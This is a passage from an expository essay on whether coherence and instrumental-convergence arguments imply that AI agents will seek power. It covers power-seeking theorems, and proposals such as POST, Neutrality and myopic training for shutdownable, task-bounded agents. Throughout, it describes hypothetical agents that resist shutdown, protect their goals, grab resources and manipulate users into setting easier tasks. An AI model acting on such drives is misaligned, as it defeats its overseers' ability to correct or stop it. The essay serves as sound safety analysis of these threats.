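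The construction can also cover what an agent would have done in other circumstances. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and we can award a point each time the agent follows its policy. But if the points are simply added up over time, an agent that can destroy itself can score more by surviving than by following its policy. For example, if the policy is to twitch twice and then step off a ledge, a robot that follows it earns three points. A robot that twitches twice, refuses to step off, and then follows the policy for another hundred steps earns 102. To make stepping off the best choice, the function has to award nothing after the first departure from the policy.

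Shah also questioned how much we can learn about danger from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If AI is dangerous, it should still be dangerous in a universe without chance, where the machine can predict everything exactly. But most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, so in that universe they constrain almost nothing. The theorem then requires little more than that the machine's ranking of outcomes be transitive, and it would be strange if transitivity alone implied that a machine would take over the world.

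Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked what an agent's preferences would have to be about for its behaviour to count as incoherent. He imagined a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences concern only the state of the world at a given moment, the traveller has spent $150 to end up back in the same place. But if those preferences concern whole trajectories, the traveller may have wanted the round trip.

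Ngo found problems with both readings. Preferences over momentary states can't express some ordinary goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand, because no single moment has to contain evidence of success. Preferences over trajectories can express that goal, but they can also express every other goal, so they rule out no behaviour. Even the restriction to states rules out less than it seems to. An agent that is indifferent between all states may do anything, and an agent that travels somewhere and back never returns to exactly the same state, because it is older and remembers the trip. Ngo concluded that it would be better to predict behaviour using Shah's openly informal notion of goal-directedness than using formal coherence.

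### Which utility functions to consider

One response is to allow only utility functions that depend on results. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* does this in a deterministic setting where only the agent's final state has value. An agent's behaviour can then conflict with having a goal. Suppose an agent can reach either of two final states, P or Q, from two different starting states, but goes to P from one and to Q from the other. No utility function that assigns different values to P and Q makes both choices optimal. A function that assigns the same value to every final state does, but it makes every policy optimal.

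This restriction excludes Ngo's thousand-year book, so one reply to him proposed a compromise, which treats two trajectories as the same outcome if nobody would ever care about the difference and no process that shapes agents would ever favour one over the other. This would allow goals that extend over time. The exact pattern of a robot's twitches would not count as an outcome, because no designer or selection process is likely to favour one random pattern over another.

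Yudkowsky has appealed to training for a similar purpose. He argues that if developers grade a system on later results, training will weed out strategies that run in circles and any preference for circular histories. This is a good reason to expect that advanced systems will care about results, but it is a premise about how people build machines. Shah said the argument needed a premise of this kind, and he thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems. The premise also leaves open how far the results extend, since a developer can grade results by scoring each translation separately or by scoring a company's profits over ten years.

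In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if treating it as an expected utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. Treating it that way might save effort. We could work out a chess program's next move by executing its source code by hand, but it is usually quicker to ask what we would do in its position if we wanted to win. It might also allow a shorter description, though it doesn't for the twitching robot. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the whole world and picks whichever action best serves the robot's contrived utility function, and it predicts the robot at least as well. The length of a program depends on the language we write it in, but changing the language shifts the difference in length by at most a fixed amount.

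Shah replied that if we used the test to argue that a system is dangerous, the same argument would apply to harmless systems. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. A mouse is goal-directed too. The test also gives little warning about a new design, because we can apply it only if we can already predict the system's behaviour well enough to compare it with a maximiser's.

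Still, requiring a utility function to make predictions rules out Shah's contrived functions, because we can't use them to predict behaviour in advance. Fernandez compares using them to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and did it. A useful utility function has to fit how the agent behaves when its circumstances change. In the earlier example of the assistant with tasks on Monday and Tuesday, we could find out which objective it has by making persuasion more effective and seeing whether it starts to persuade its user.

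### Grace's force towards coherence

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She points out that even if any behaviour could be coherent, a coherent agent may be more likely to behave in some ways than in others. She adds that coherence depends on whether the behaviour serves the preferences the agent actually has, so an observer who finds a utility function that fits the behaviour hasn't shown that the agent is coherent.

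She describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. Someone could invent preferences that justify all three steps, such as a fondness for agreeing to offers. But if the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and keep their money, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

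Pressure towards coherence could lead an agent to revise its own preferences, lead its makers to revise them, or help consistent agents outcompete others. Grace expects that revision would usually leave an agent with a tidier version of its earlier preferences. An agent that is vague about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue purchases, or something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. Because it no longer works against itself, it will also push the world more forcefully in one direction. Grace therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence is usually pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

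She doesn't claim to know how strong it is. People still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but engineers took only decades to build machines with some of the abilities that evolution took that long to produce in people.

One of Grace's examples applies to task-specific goals. Suppose an agent values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. Grace agrees that this agent is consistent and so has no internal reason to change, but its owner has a reason to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the agent then pays $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have done worse than they could have. An agent with a different exchange rate in each task is in the same position. Its owner might want to make the rates agree, but consistent prices would not make the agent care about what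 happens after the task is over.

Shah answered that Grace had started with an agent that already cares about things, probably fairly simple ones. He accepted that such an agent might go from weakly having goals to strongly having them, but his own argument concerned the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. He said it was questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could be accurately described as caring about anything, and thought the same might be true of a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions using a large store of rules. Grace agreed with most of this, and suggested that the pressure is probably absent for systems with no goals and of unknown strength for the rest.

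Ngo made the more basic objection that nobody has a satisfactory account of the preferences Grace relies on, which are supposed to be inside the agent and distinct from its behaviour. In a footnote, Grace falls back on a tendency to favour some outcomes across many circumstances. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but people don't have health points inside them. Someone replied in the same discussion that theorems showing doctors how to set priorities with health points would be a great advance, even if nobody could define "damage" exactly. Ngo agreed that such theorems might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but he would not want anyone to use them to design an artificial liver. Engineers who want to build a machine with suitable goals are like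 the liver designer, so the objection matters more to them than to someone who only wants to predict which machines will succeed in a market.

### Omohundro's drives

In his 2008 paper, Omohundro defined an AI system as one that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world, so he assumed goals rather than deriving them from intelligence. He then considered what nearly all such systems would do. His example was a seemingly harmless robot built to play chess. If the robot's utility is the number of games it wins over its whole future, each of the drives he described follows from its effect on that number.

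- Self-improvement: a better program wins more games, so the robot has a reason to rewrite itself.
- Rationality: inconsistent choices waste effort, so it has a reason to turn vague goals into an explicit utility function and to maximise it.
- Protecting its utility function: if someone makes it care about something else, it will stop trying to win at chess.
- Avoiding counterfeit utility: if it learns to register wins without playing, its records will show more wins but it will win fewer games.
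- Self-protection: it can't win games after someone has switched it off.
- Acquiring resources: more computers, energy and money allow it to play more games, or better ones.

Omohundro warned that without special precautions a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

Having a utility function is not enough to give an agent reason to protect itself or acquire resources. Self-protection helps only if the function counts later events, and resources help only if the outcome can still be improved. The agent must also be able to affect its survival and its resources. Chess programs have played better than any human for decades without taking over other machines, because they choose only among moves on the board and score only the resulting position.

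In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned the point about resources into a theorem. They assumed that extra resources always let the agent carry out a strategy with strictly higher utility. Under that assumption, if the agent doesn't care what happens in a region that contains useful resources, every optimal strategy uses them up, even if people live there. The twitching robot doesn't satisfy the assumption because resources wouldn't help it. We can apply this kind of theorem to a utility function only if we know that more resources would serve it, so the theorem doesn't establish how common such functions are.

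### A dead end and a hub

We can estimate how common they are in a small example. An agent has two moves. One leads to a dead end, D, where it stays for good. The other leads to a hub, from which it can reach one of three final outcomes, A, B or C. Suppose we know nothing about the agent's utility function, so we draw a value for each of the four final outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero.

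Each outcome has a 1/4 chance of being the best, and the agent should choose the dead end only if D is the best. The hub is therefore the better move with probability 3/4. If n outcomes lay beyond the hub, that probability would be n/(n + 1). The agent can prefer the hub without valuing it for itself, because most of the outcomes it might want lie beyond it, much as most of the things a person might want are easier to get with money.

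The result changes if the agent cares mainly about its immediate future. Give the hub itself a random value h, and let a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 measure how much the agent cares about each later step compared with the one before. Once we rescale the totals, the agent should go to the hub when

(1 − γ)·h + γ·max(A, B, C) > D

If all the values are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that D falls below a given number is that number. The chance that the hub is better is therefore the average of the left-hand side. The average of h is 1/2 and the average of the largest of three values is 3/4, so the chance is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4. This is 1/2 when γ is 0 and only the next state counts, and it rises toward 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

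Other changes to the utility function can remove the hub's advantage too.

| What the utility function ranks | Chance that the hub is the better move |
|---|---|
| The four final outcomes, independently | 3/4 |
| Only the next state | 1/2 |
| The final outcomes, with A, B and C always equal | 1/2 |
| Whole histories, with three useless buttons at the dead end | 1/2 |
| The four final outcomes, with a cost of 0.25 for using the hub | about 1/2 |

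In the third row, the agent can choose among three outcomes at the hub but doesn't care which it gets, so having a choice is worth nothing to it. This could be true of an agent with a task-local goal if A, B and C differed only in ways irrelevant to its task.

The fourth row connects the example to Shah's construction. Suppose the agent can press one of three buttons at the dead end, none of which does anything. If its utility function ranks whole histories, including which button it pressed, three histories go through the dead end and three go through the hub. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the hub loses its advantage. A tendency to keep options open therefore depends on a utility function that ignores most details of what the agent does.

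The cost in the last row might be effort, or harm to others that the agent dislikes. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, a cost c reduces the chance that the hub is the better move to 3/4 − c + c⁴/4, which is about 1/2 when c is 0.25. More outcomes beyond the hub would offset some of this reduction, but even with a very large number of them, the dead end would still be better about one time in four at that cost.

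### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) generalised this kind of reasoning using Markov decision processes. In these, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy earns the greatest possible total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ.

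They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. For each possible reward function R, take the greatest discounted total V* that the agent could earn starting from state s. Subtract the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and average the result over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, and the hub in the example has power 3/4.

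The theorems apply when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another. Two sets of options are copies if we can turn one into the other by relabelling states. In the example, swapping D with A turns the single option at the dead end into one of the three at the hub. Turner and colleagues prove that, under such conditions, keeping a range of options available is optimal for most reward functions. If the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, moving towards larger sets of possible final states is also optimal for most reward functions. These symmetries exist in many environments where someone can shut the agent down or destroy it, because shutdown is a dead end and continued operation usually isn't.

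"Most" here is measured across all the ways of shuffling a given reward function's numbers among the states, so it doesn't require drawing reward functions at random. Suppose the numbers for the four final outcomes are 9, 5, 2 and 1. They can be arranged in 24 ways. The dead end gets the 9 in six of them, so the hub is better in the other 18. The original theorems guarantee that power-seeking is optimal in at least half of the shuffles. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three quarters for an environment in which an agent that maximises average reward can end up in a dead end or in one of three other resting places. It adds that perhaps only one in a million reward functions over states would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

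These results are about optimal policies. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to extend them to the policies that real systems learn, and they make no claim about when AI might seek power on a large scale. Their measure of power also depends on which reward functions we average over. If we average only over functions that reward the dead end, the dead end has the most power.

These counts are hard to turn into a forecast because developers don't assign rewards at random. If training reliably rewards a system for stopping when its user tells it to, the 9 is on the dead end, and the 18 arrangements that favour the hub are irrelevant. Turner acknowledged that the reward functions people provide might be unusual in this way, but thought we could still learn a great deal from the theorems about the pressures that optimisation creates. The theorems are a reason to expect that an agent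 with a randomly mistaken goal, defined over states and extending far into the future, will avoid shutdown, but how often training produces such goals is an empirical question.

### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines how much of this can be used in an argument for catastrophe. He follows another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, in separating two claims that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence combines. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would increase an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Thorstad adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that these agents are likely to pursue those means so far that, if they succeeded, humanity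 would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An agent can therefore find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it.

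His example is consistent with expected utility theory, because a single utility function can include fairness and other people's welfare. Those values then act like the cost of using the hub. How well they protect people depends on the rest of the function. If an agent gets one point for every game of chess it wins, with no upper limit, and loses a million points for disempowering humanity, it will disempower humanity once it expects to win more than a million extra games by doing so. Thorstad calls this possibility "rapid swamping". If the total value of extra wins levels off below a million points, those wins can never outweigh the loss.

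The argument for catastrophe therefore needs some reason to expect that a machine's goals will be wrong by a large amount. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. Thorstad considers two ways training can produce the wrong goals. First, developers may reward something that only approximates what they want. One program, whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Second, a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. An agent that learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but he finds no example of an error nearly as large as the argument needs, and he notes that many of them involve very simple systems.

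He thinks more capable systems will misunderstand less. To illustrate this, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands what people mean by such a request. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do while pursuing the goal, since a system can describe the right action and still be disposed to take another.

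Thorstad concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The hub example suggests why the theorems fall short. It shows which of two moves is better, but not how far the agent will go or what it will do to anyone in its way. Gallow asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do, and his results were mixed. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open, but he found no similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

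The philosopher Christian Tarsney argued in 2025 that it is partly true that power is useful for most goals, but that this may not help us much to predict behaviour. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. A laboratory gives more power to an agent that wants to cure a disease, and a television station gives more to one that wants to win an election. Tarsney thinks we can predict more about an agent with a good chance of gaining almost complete power, because that much power would be useful for nearly any goal.

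### Keeping the same goal

The prediction that an agent will resist correction depends on whether its utility function stays the same. Omohundro argues that an agent judges any proposed change to its utility function by the function it has now. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to make it love burning them. The changed agent would enjoy the fires, but the present agent cares only about the books, so it will go to great lengths to prevent the change.

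Suppose a chess robot wins ten games a day and has thirty days left to play. At the end of the first day, its owner will make it care about checkers instead, and it will win no more chess games. The robot can spend the first day preventing the change instead of playing. It wins 290 games if it resists and ten if it doesn't. An agent that values only the present day's games would lose those ten by resisting and gain nothing it values.

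Omohundro described some exceptions. If a utility function refers to itself, for instance by assigning value to having a different one, the agent may want to change it. If memory is very scarce, an agent might discard the part of its utility function that deals with situations it no longer expects to meet. An agent might also adopt a taste for revenge to deter attackers, as long as they can see that the change is real.

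Ngo observed that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. A critic replied that if an agent can predict that it will later want something else, its present and future selves could both do better by agreeing to act on a compromise between their goals. This reply resembles Wentworth and Lorell's argument that an agent would make contracts with itself. The reply works only if the two selves care about the same period. The Monday-only assistant would gain nothing from such an agreement, because nothing its Tuesday self does can raise Monday's score.

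In 2022, the writer nostalgebraist challenged the assumption, common in writing on AI alignment, that an advanced system has one final goal that its own workings will never alter. In such a system, an outer process, which nostalgebraist calls a wrapper, directs all the system's abilities toward that goal. Humans are intelligent without being organised this way, since their goals shift as they learn and reflect, and a system could be very good at many particular tasks without a wrapper. Omohundro's argument does not by itself answer this challenge, because it shows why an agent that already has a long-term goal would protect it but barely addresses how a system without one would acquire one.

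One possible answer is that a little goal-directedness is enough to start the process. If part of a system pursues a long-term goal, that part may gradually remove whatever gets in its way, until the whole system serves the goal. When someone suggested this in the discussion of Shah's 2018 argument, Shah thought it seemed right, but noted that a proof would need some assumption about the rest of the system, to show that the goal-directed part would outcompete the others. In a person, for example, a strong ambition competes with habits and affections that may be strong enough to resist it.

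Competition between agents might also favour fixed goals. Grace points out that a company with three successive chief executives, each with different priorities, wastes effort starting and abandoning projects even if none of them tries to block the others. An agent that cares about the distant future could also easily gain influence by trading with agents that don't. It could offer them whatever they want until the year 2200 in return for everything after that date, and they would have no reason to refuse. But this explains only why an agent with a long-term goal might do well against the others, and it assumes that at least one competitor already has such a goal.

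## When a task goal stays within its task

Developers who want an agent with no stake in the distant future have to limit its goal. They can make its reward depend on the task, set a date after which nothing counts, or train it to have no preference about which tasks it gets. The earlier example of the assistant with tasks on Monday and Tuesday shows how these designs differ. If the assistant persuades its user, it earns 6 points on Monday instead of 8, but its chance of getting an easy task on Tuesday rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The easy task is worth 10 points, and the alternative is worth 5.

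### A reward that depends on the task

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a tempting first attempt at giving a system task-specific goals, which is to write a reward function R(s, c) that depends on the current state s and the context c. The system gets reward for good translations when the user asks for a translation, and for working code when the user asks for code. Within any one context, it behaves like a task-specific agent.

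The trouble starts if the system goes on running from one task to the next and cares about all the reward it collects. A trajectory τ is then a sequence of states and contexts, (s₁, c₁) to (s_T, c_T), and its utility is

U(τ) = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

This function is a global objective because it is fixed and covers the whole trajectory. The contexts are features of the world that the system might be able to change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the system has an incentive to enter contexts that deliver more reward and stay in them, for instance by manipulating its user into giving instructions that are easier to satisfy. Our assistant persuades under this function, because doing so scores 15.5 rather than 13.5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat resistance to shutdown as a special case, since a system that shuts down moves to a context that never delivers any reward.

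A similar problem arises when the reward tracks what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a separate reward function for each state of mind the person might be in, and lets the AI's actions change that state of mind. Suppose that on Monday the user wants the hard task done the next day, but the assistant persuades them to choose the easy one, and on Tuesday they are glad they did. The assistant did harm according to the user's Monday preferences but good according to their Tuesday ones. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for such cases and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

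A designer could keep the sum and try to make every context equally rewarding. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proposal of this kind, which adds a correcting term to the utility function so that staying on and shutting down always have the same expected utility. For our assistant, the correction would be a bonus of 5 points whenever the user sets a hard task. Tuesday is then worth 10 points whichever task the user sets, so persuasion only loses the assistant 2 points.

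The bonus doesn't have to be exactly right here. Persuasion shifts the probability by 0.8, so the assistant gains from it only if an easy task is worth over 2.5 points more than a hard one. But that margin exists only because the assistant loses points by persuading. If it could persuade its user with one well-chosen sentence and lose only 0.08 points, a difference of just over 0.1 would be enough. The designer would then need to know how well the assistant expects to do at every task it might receive, and too large a bonus would give the assistant a reason to seek hard tasks instead.

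### Goals that end with the task

This problem doesn't arise for many AI systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a theorem prover or a robot vacuum does a limited amount of computation on its input and stops when it has an answer or runs out of time. It can't try to get itself better inputs, because it has no representation of the world that the inputs come from. An assistant that understands its situation lacks this protection, so the limit has to come from its goal.

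One option is a time-bounded utility function, which ignores everything after a deadline. The assistant does its work straightforwardly if the deadline is midnight on Monday, but resorts to persuasion if it is midnight on Tuesday. The deadline therefore has to fall between the tasks, which is hard to arrange if they overlap or nobody knows how long they will take. Cullen and colleagues mention a proposal to use such functions to make an agent prefer shutting down after a set period. The agent may still resist an earlier shutdown, because if the user changes their mind at noon, it has twelve hours of utility left to protect before midnight.

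A myopic agent has a much shorter horizon. *MONA* (2025), whose title stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", contrasts two ways of training an agent by reinforcement learning. Ordinary training looks for behaviour that maximises the expected discounted sum of present and future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Myopic training counts only the reward for the next action:

π(s) = the action a with the highest r(s, a)

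Here π is the agent's policy. If each day is one step, this agent works honestly on Monday. *MONA* ends a step whenever the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, so a day of conversation contains many steps. The method is meant to prevent schemes in which early actions earn little themselves but set up a large undeserved reward later. An assistant that softened up its user over ten messages would be running such a scheme, even if it sent all ten on Monday.

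Removing an assistant's reason to scheme also removes its reason to prepare for later tasks. Suppose it can spend part of Monday writing notes that would help with a hard task on Tuesday. Writing them would lower its Monday score by 1 point and raise its score on the hard task by 3. The user might well want the notes, but an assistant that counts only Monday's score won't write them.

*MONA* supplies the missing foresight by including an overseer's approval in the reward. An overseer who expects the notes to be useful can add 2 points for writing them, and the assistant then writes them because 7 + 2 is more than 8. The overseer has to judge the action by its expected usefulness before seeing the results, because feedback from later results would bring back the original problem. Such an agent can still steer future tasks, but only in ways its overseer approves of. For example, the assistant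 would persuade the user if the overseer added more than 2 points for doing so.

These are rules for training, and the trained agent may care about something else, for the reasons Drexler gave about reward and utility. Even a perfectly myopic goal is weaker protection than it sounds, because it gives the assistant no reason to persuade its user but also no reason to refrain. If persuasion didn't lower Monday's score, both choices would score 8, and something other than the goal would have to decide between them.

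### Gaps between schedules

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a third design for assistants that keep running across many tasks. They define a schedule as a list of contexts and the times when each takes effect. The agent has a complete ranking of the trajectories that share a schedule, but a preferential gap between any two with different schedules. Our example has two possible schedules, because Monday's task is fixed and Tuesday's can be easy or hard.

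| Monday's choice | Two-day score with an easy Tuesday | Two-day score with a hard Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Work straight | 18 | 13 |
| Persuade the user | 16 | 11 |

The assistant can compare two numbers in the same column, but not in different columns. The extra 5 points for an easy task therefore no longer attract it, and an extra 500 wouldn't either. Unlike with a correcting term, the designer needn't work out what each task is worth, because a gap in the assistant's preferences remains however much one side improves, whereas any improvement to one side ends exact indifference.

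So the assistant has no preference for persuading, but we still don't know what it will do on Monday. Suppose persuasion always worked, and the user always set a hard task if the assistant didn't try it. The assistant would then choose between 16 in the first column and 13 in the second, and either would be permissible. If it picked at random, it would try to persuade its user half the time. In the actual example, each choice is a lottery over both columns. A ranking of trajectories within schedules isn't enough to rank lotteries that mix schedules, so we need another rule.

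### Thornley's proposal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted their design from Thornley's work on shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Several theorems suggest that agents will often have an incentive to interfere with the button. Cullen and colleagues, who include Thornley, observe that these theorems all assume complete preferences, so agents with incomplete preferences might not have this incentive.

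*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes agents that satisfy POST, or "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory's length is the time the agent runs before it shuts down. A POST-satisfying agent that likes paperclips prefers more of them to fewer if it will run for 100 steps either way. It has no preference between running for 100 steps and running for 200, no matter how many paperclips each would yield.

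This raises the same worry about random choice, since an agent with no preference between lengths might resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that a competent agent can never choose a length with certainty. Whatever it does, it should give every length at least a tiny probability, because an agent that updates on evidence in the standard way can never raise a probability from zero. It therefore chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths with different probabilities. Thornley proves a rule for these choices, which he calls Neutrality, from POST and some conditions he expects competent agents to meet. The agent chooses one lottery over another if the first is at least as good given every possible length and better given at least one.

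The main extra condition is that the agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it doesn't prefer to one another. For example, a customer is about to get a free ice cream, and a spin of a wheel will decide the flavour. The customer has no preference between any of the flavours. For a dollar, the person behind the counter will bias the wheel towards one of them. Thornley thinks the customer would always keep the dollar, because there is no point in paying to make a flavour more likely if you don't prefer it to the others.

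For our assistant, persuasion plays the same role as the bribe. If we replace lengths with schedules, working straight scores 18 rather than 16 given an easy Tuesday, and 13 rather than 11 given a hard one, so a neutral assistant works straight. It doesn't use the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 that made persuasion worthwhile for the two-day maximiser. In one of Thornley's examples, resisting shutdown leaves an agent with one fewer paperclip but raises its chance of running for longer from 0.1 to 0.9. A maximiser would resist, since it would expect 1.8 paperclips instead of 1.2. A neutral agent allows the shutdown, because it would have one more paperclip at either length.

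Drexler made a related distinction about AI systems that give advice. Optimising such a system for results gives it an incentive to manipulate its clients' decisions, but optimising it for results conditional on each action a client might take need not create that incentive. He warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better for some schedules and worse for others. The notes are such a case. Writing them changes the score from 18 to 17 given an easy Tuesday and from 13 to 15 given a hard one. For these choices Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. Writing u(X | l) for the utility of lottery X given length l, the agent takes X over Y when

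Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

with both sums running over the possible lengths. This is expected utility with the probabilities of the lengths left out. Using schedules again, the notes score 17 + 15 = 32 and working straight scores 18 + 13 = 31, so the assistant writes the notes. It still doesn't persuade, since that scores only 16 + 11 = 27. Developers can give the cases unequal weights by rescaling the utilities during training. With a weight of q on a hard Tuesday and 1 − q on an easy one, the notes are worth writing if 2q is greater than 1 − q, which means q above 1/3.

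Unlike the Monday-only assistant, this one prepares for future tasks without trying to influence which ones it gets. It behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect which task comes next. Thornley points out that its preferences over the lotteries it will actually face are complete, and the gaps matter because of how they shape those preferences. If the assistant traded Monday's points for Tuesday's at a constant rate, an observer could correctly infer a single utility function for those choices, but not that the assistant wanted an easy Tuesday.

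### Training the gaps

POST concerns only what an agent chooses. Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random, so developers can aim to train random choice directly. Cullen and colleagues place an agent in the same small grid many times. It collects coins there and can press a button that delays its shutdown. For a coin of value c in run number i, the reward is

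λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the greatest value it could have collected at that length. Dividing by m means that a longer run with more coins in reach pays no better than a shorter one. The first factor discourages repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice will have its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it does so a third time, and by about 1.11 if it switches. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate, and the best policy is to choose each length half the time.

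Cullen and colleagues have tried this on small agents and a language model, but only for run lengths, not for schedules of tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the method may not carry over to switches of context and that it is still unclear how to engineer such gaps at scale. Scale is a difficulty because schedules can far outnumber lengths. An agent that might run for up to thirty days has thirty possible run lengths, counted in whole days. If it can receive any of ten tasks each day, a thirty-day run has 10³⁰ possible schedules.

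A designer would also have to decide what counts as a new context whenever users clarify, amend or withdraw their instructions. Suppose the assistant could spend a little effort asking its user which of two file formats they want. If each possible answer starts a different context, asking uses effort to shift probability between schedules, and a neutral assistant won't do it. If the answer only adds information about the present task, asking is worthwhile.

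### Where neutrality fails or costs too much

Everything so far depends on persuasion leaving the agent less able to achieve its goals within each schedule. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always does this, because it uses time, energy or computing power that could have gone towards those goals. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. He considers such accidents manageable, since people can provide several ways to shut the agent down.

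A less obvious exception arises when persuading gives the assistant evidence about its user. If the assistant tries to persuade its user and then gets an easy task, it has learned that the user is easily swayed, and might expect lenient marking on Tuesday as well. If it expects leniency to add x points, persuading scores 16 + x given an easy Tuesday, and the basic rule no longer applies when x is more than 2. Under Neutrality+ the total for persuading is 27 + x, so the assistant persuades if x is more than 4. Thornley replies to the corresponding problem about shutdown that succeeding with a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of the agent's power, so an agent with this motive would put very few resources into resisting and almost certainly fail. His reply seems weaker for persuasion, because a single sentence takes few resources and sometimes works.

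Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent cares about its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 legally, with a 1% chance of then being shut down, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it keeps running, it will add another $100. The expected totals are $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing leaves the balance $1 higher whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley answers that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike theft, which they could not do if it resisted shutdown.

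Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this kind of reasoning gives up too much. He compares it to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because you will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money. That argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In his grid example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button to collect both coins, while a neutral agent randomises between the short game and the long one. The longer game could offer any number of extra coins, so there is no limit to how much the neutral agent might miss.

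Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collects at the game length it chose, and they admit that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people mean by the word. But to do well on that second measure, an agent would have to prefer longer games. The same preference might lead it to resist shutdown, so it's hard to see how a designer working within this framework could get the extra coins without that risk.

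Steering is sometimes useful. A good human assistant might spend ten minutes on Monday explaining that the data for the hard task won't arrive until Wednesday, so Tuesday would be better spent on something else. A neutral assistant wouldn't give up any of Monday's score to say this. The user could make such warnings part of Monday's task, but would have to think of it first.

### Bounded ends and unbounded means

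None of these designs restricts what an agent will do for the sake of its current task. Suppose Monday's task is pass or fail, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure, and nothing after Monday counts. One plan succeeds with probability 0.99, and another uses extra resources to succeed with probability 0.999. The second plan's expected utility is higher by 0.009, so a maximiser will choose it unless its goal subtracts more than 0.009 for using the extra resources. If its goal includes no penalty for using resources, it will use them for any increase in the probability of success.

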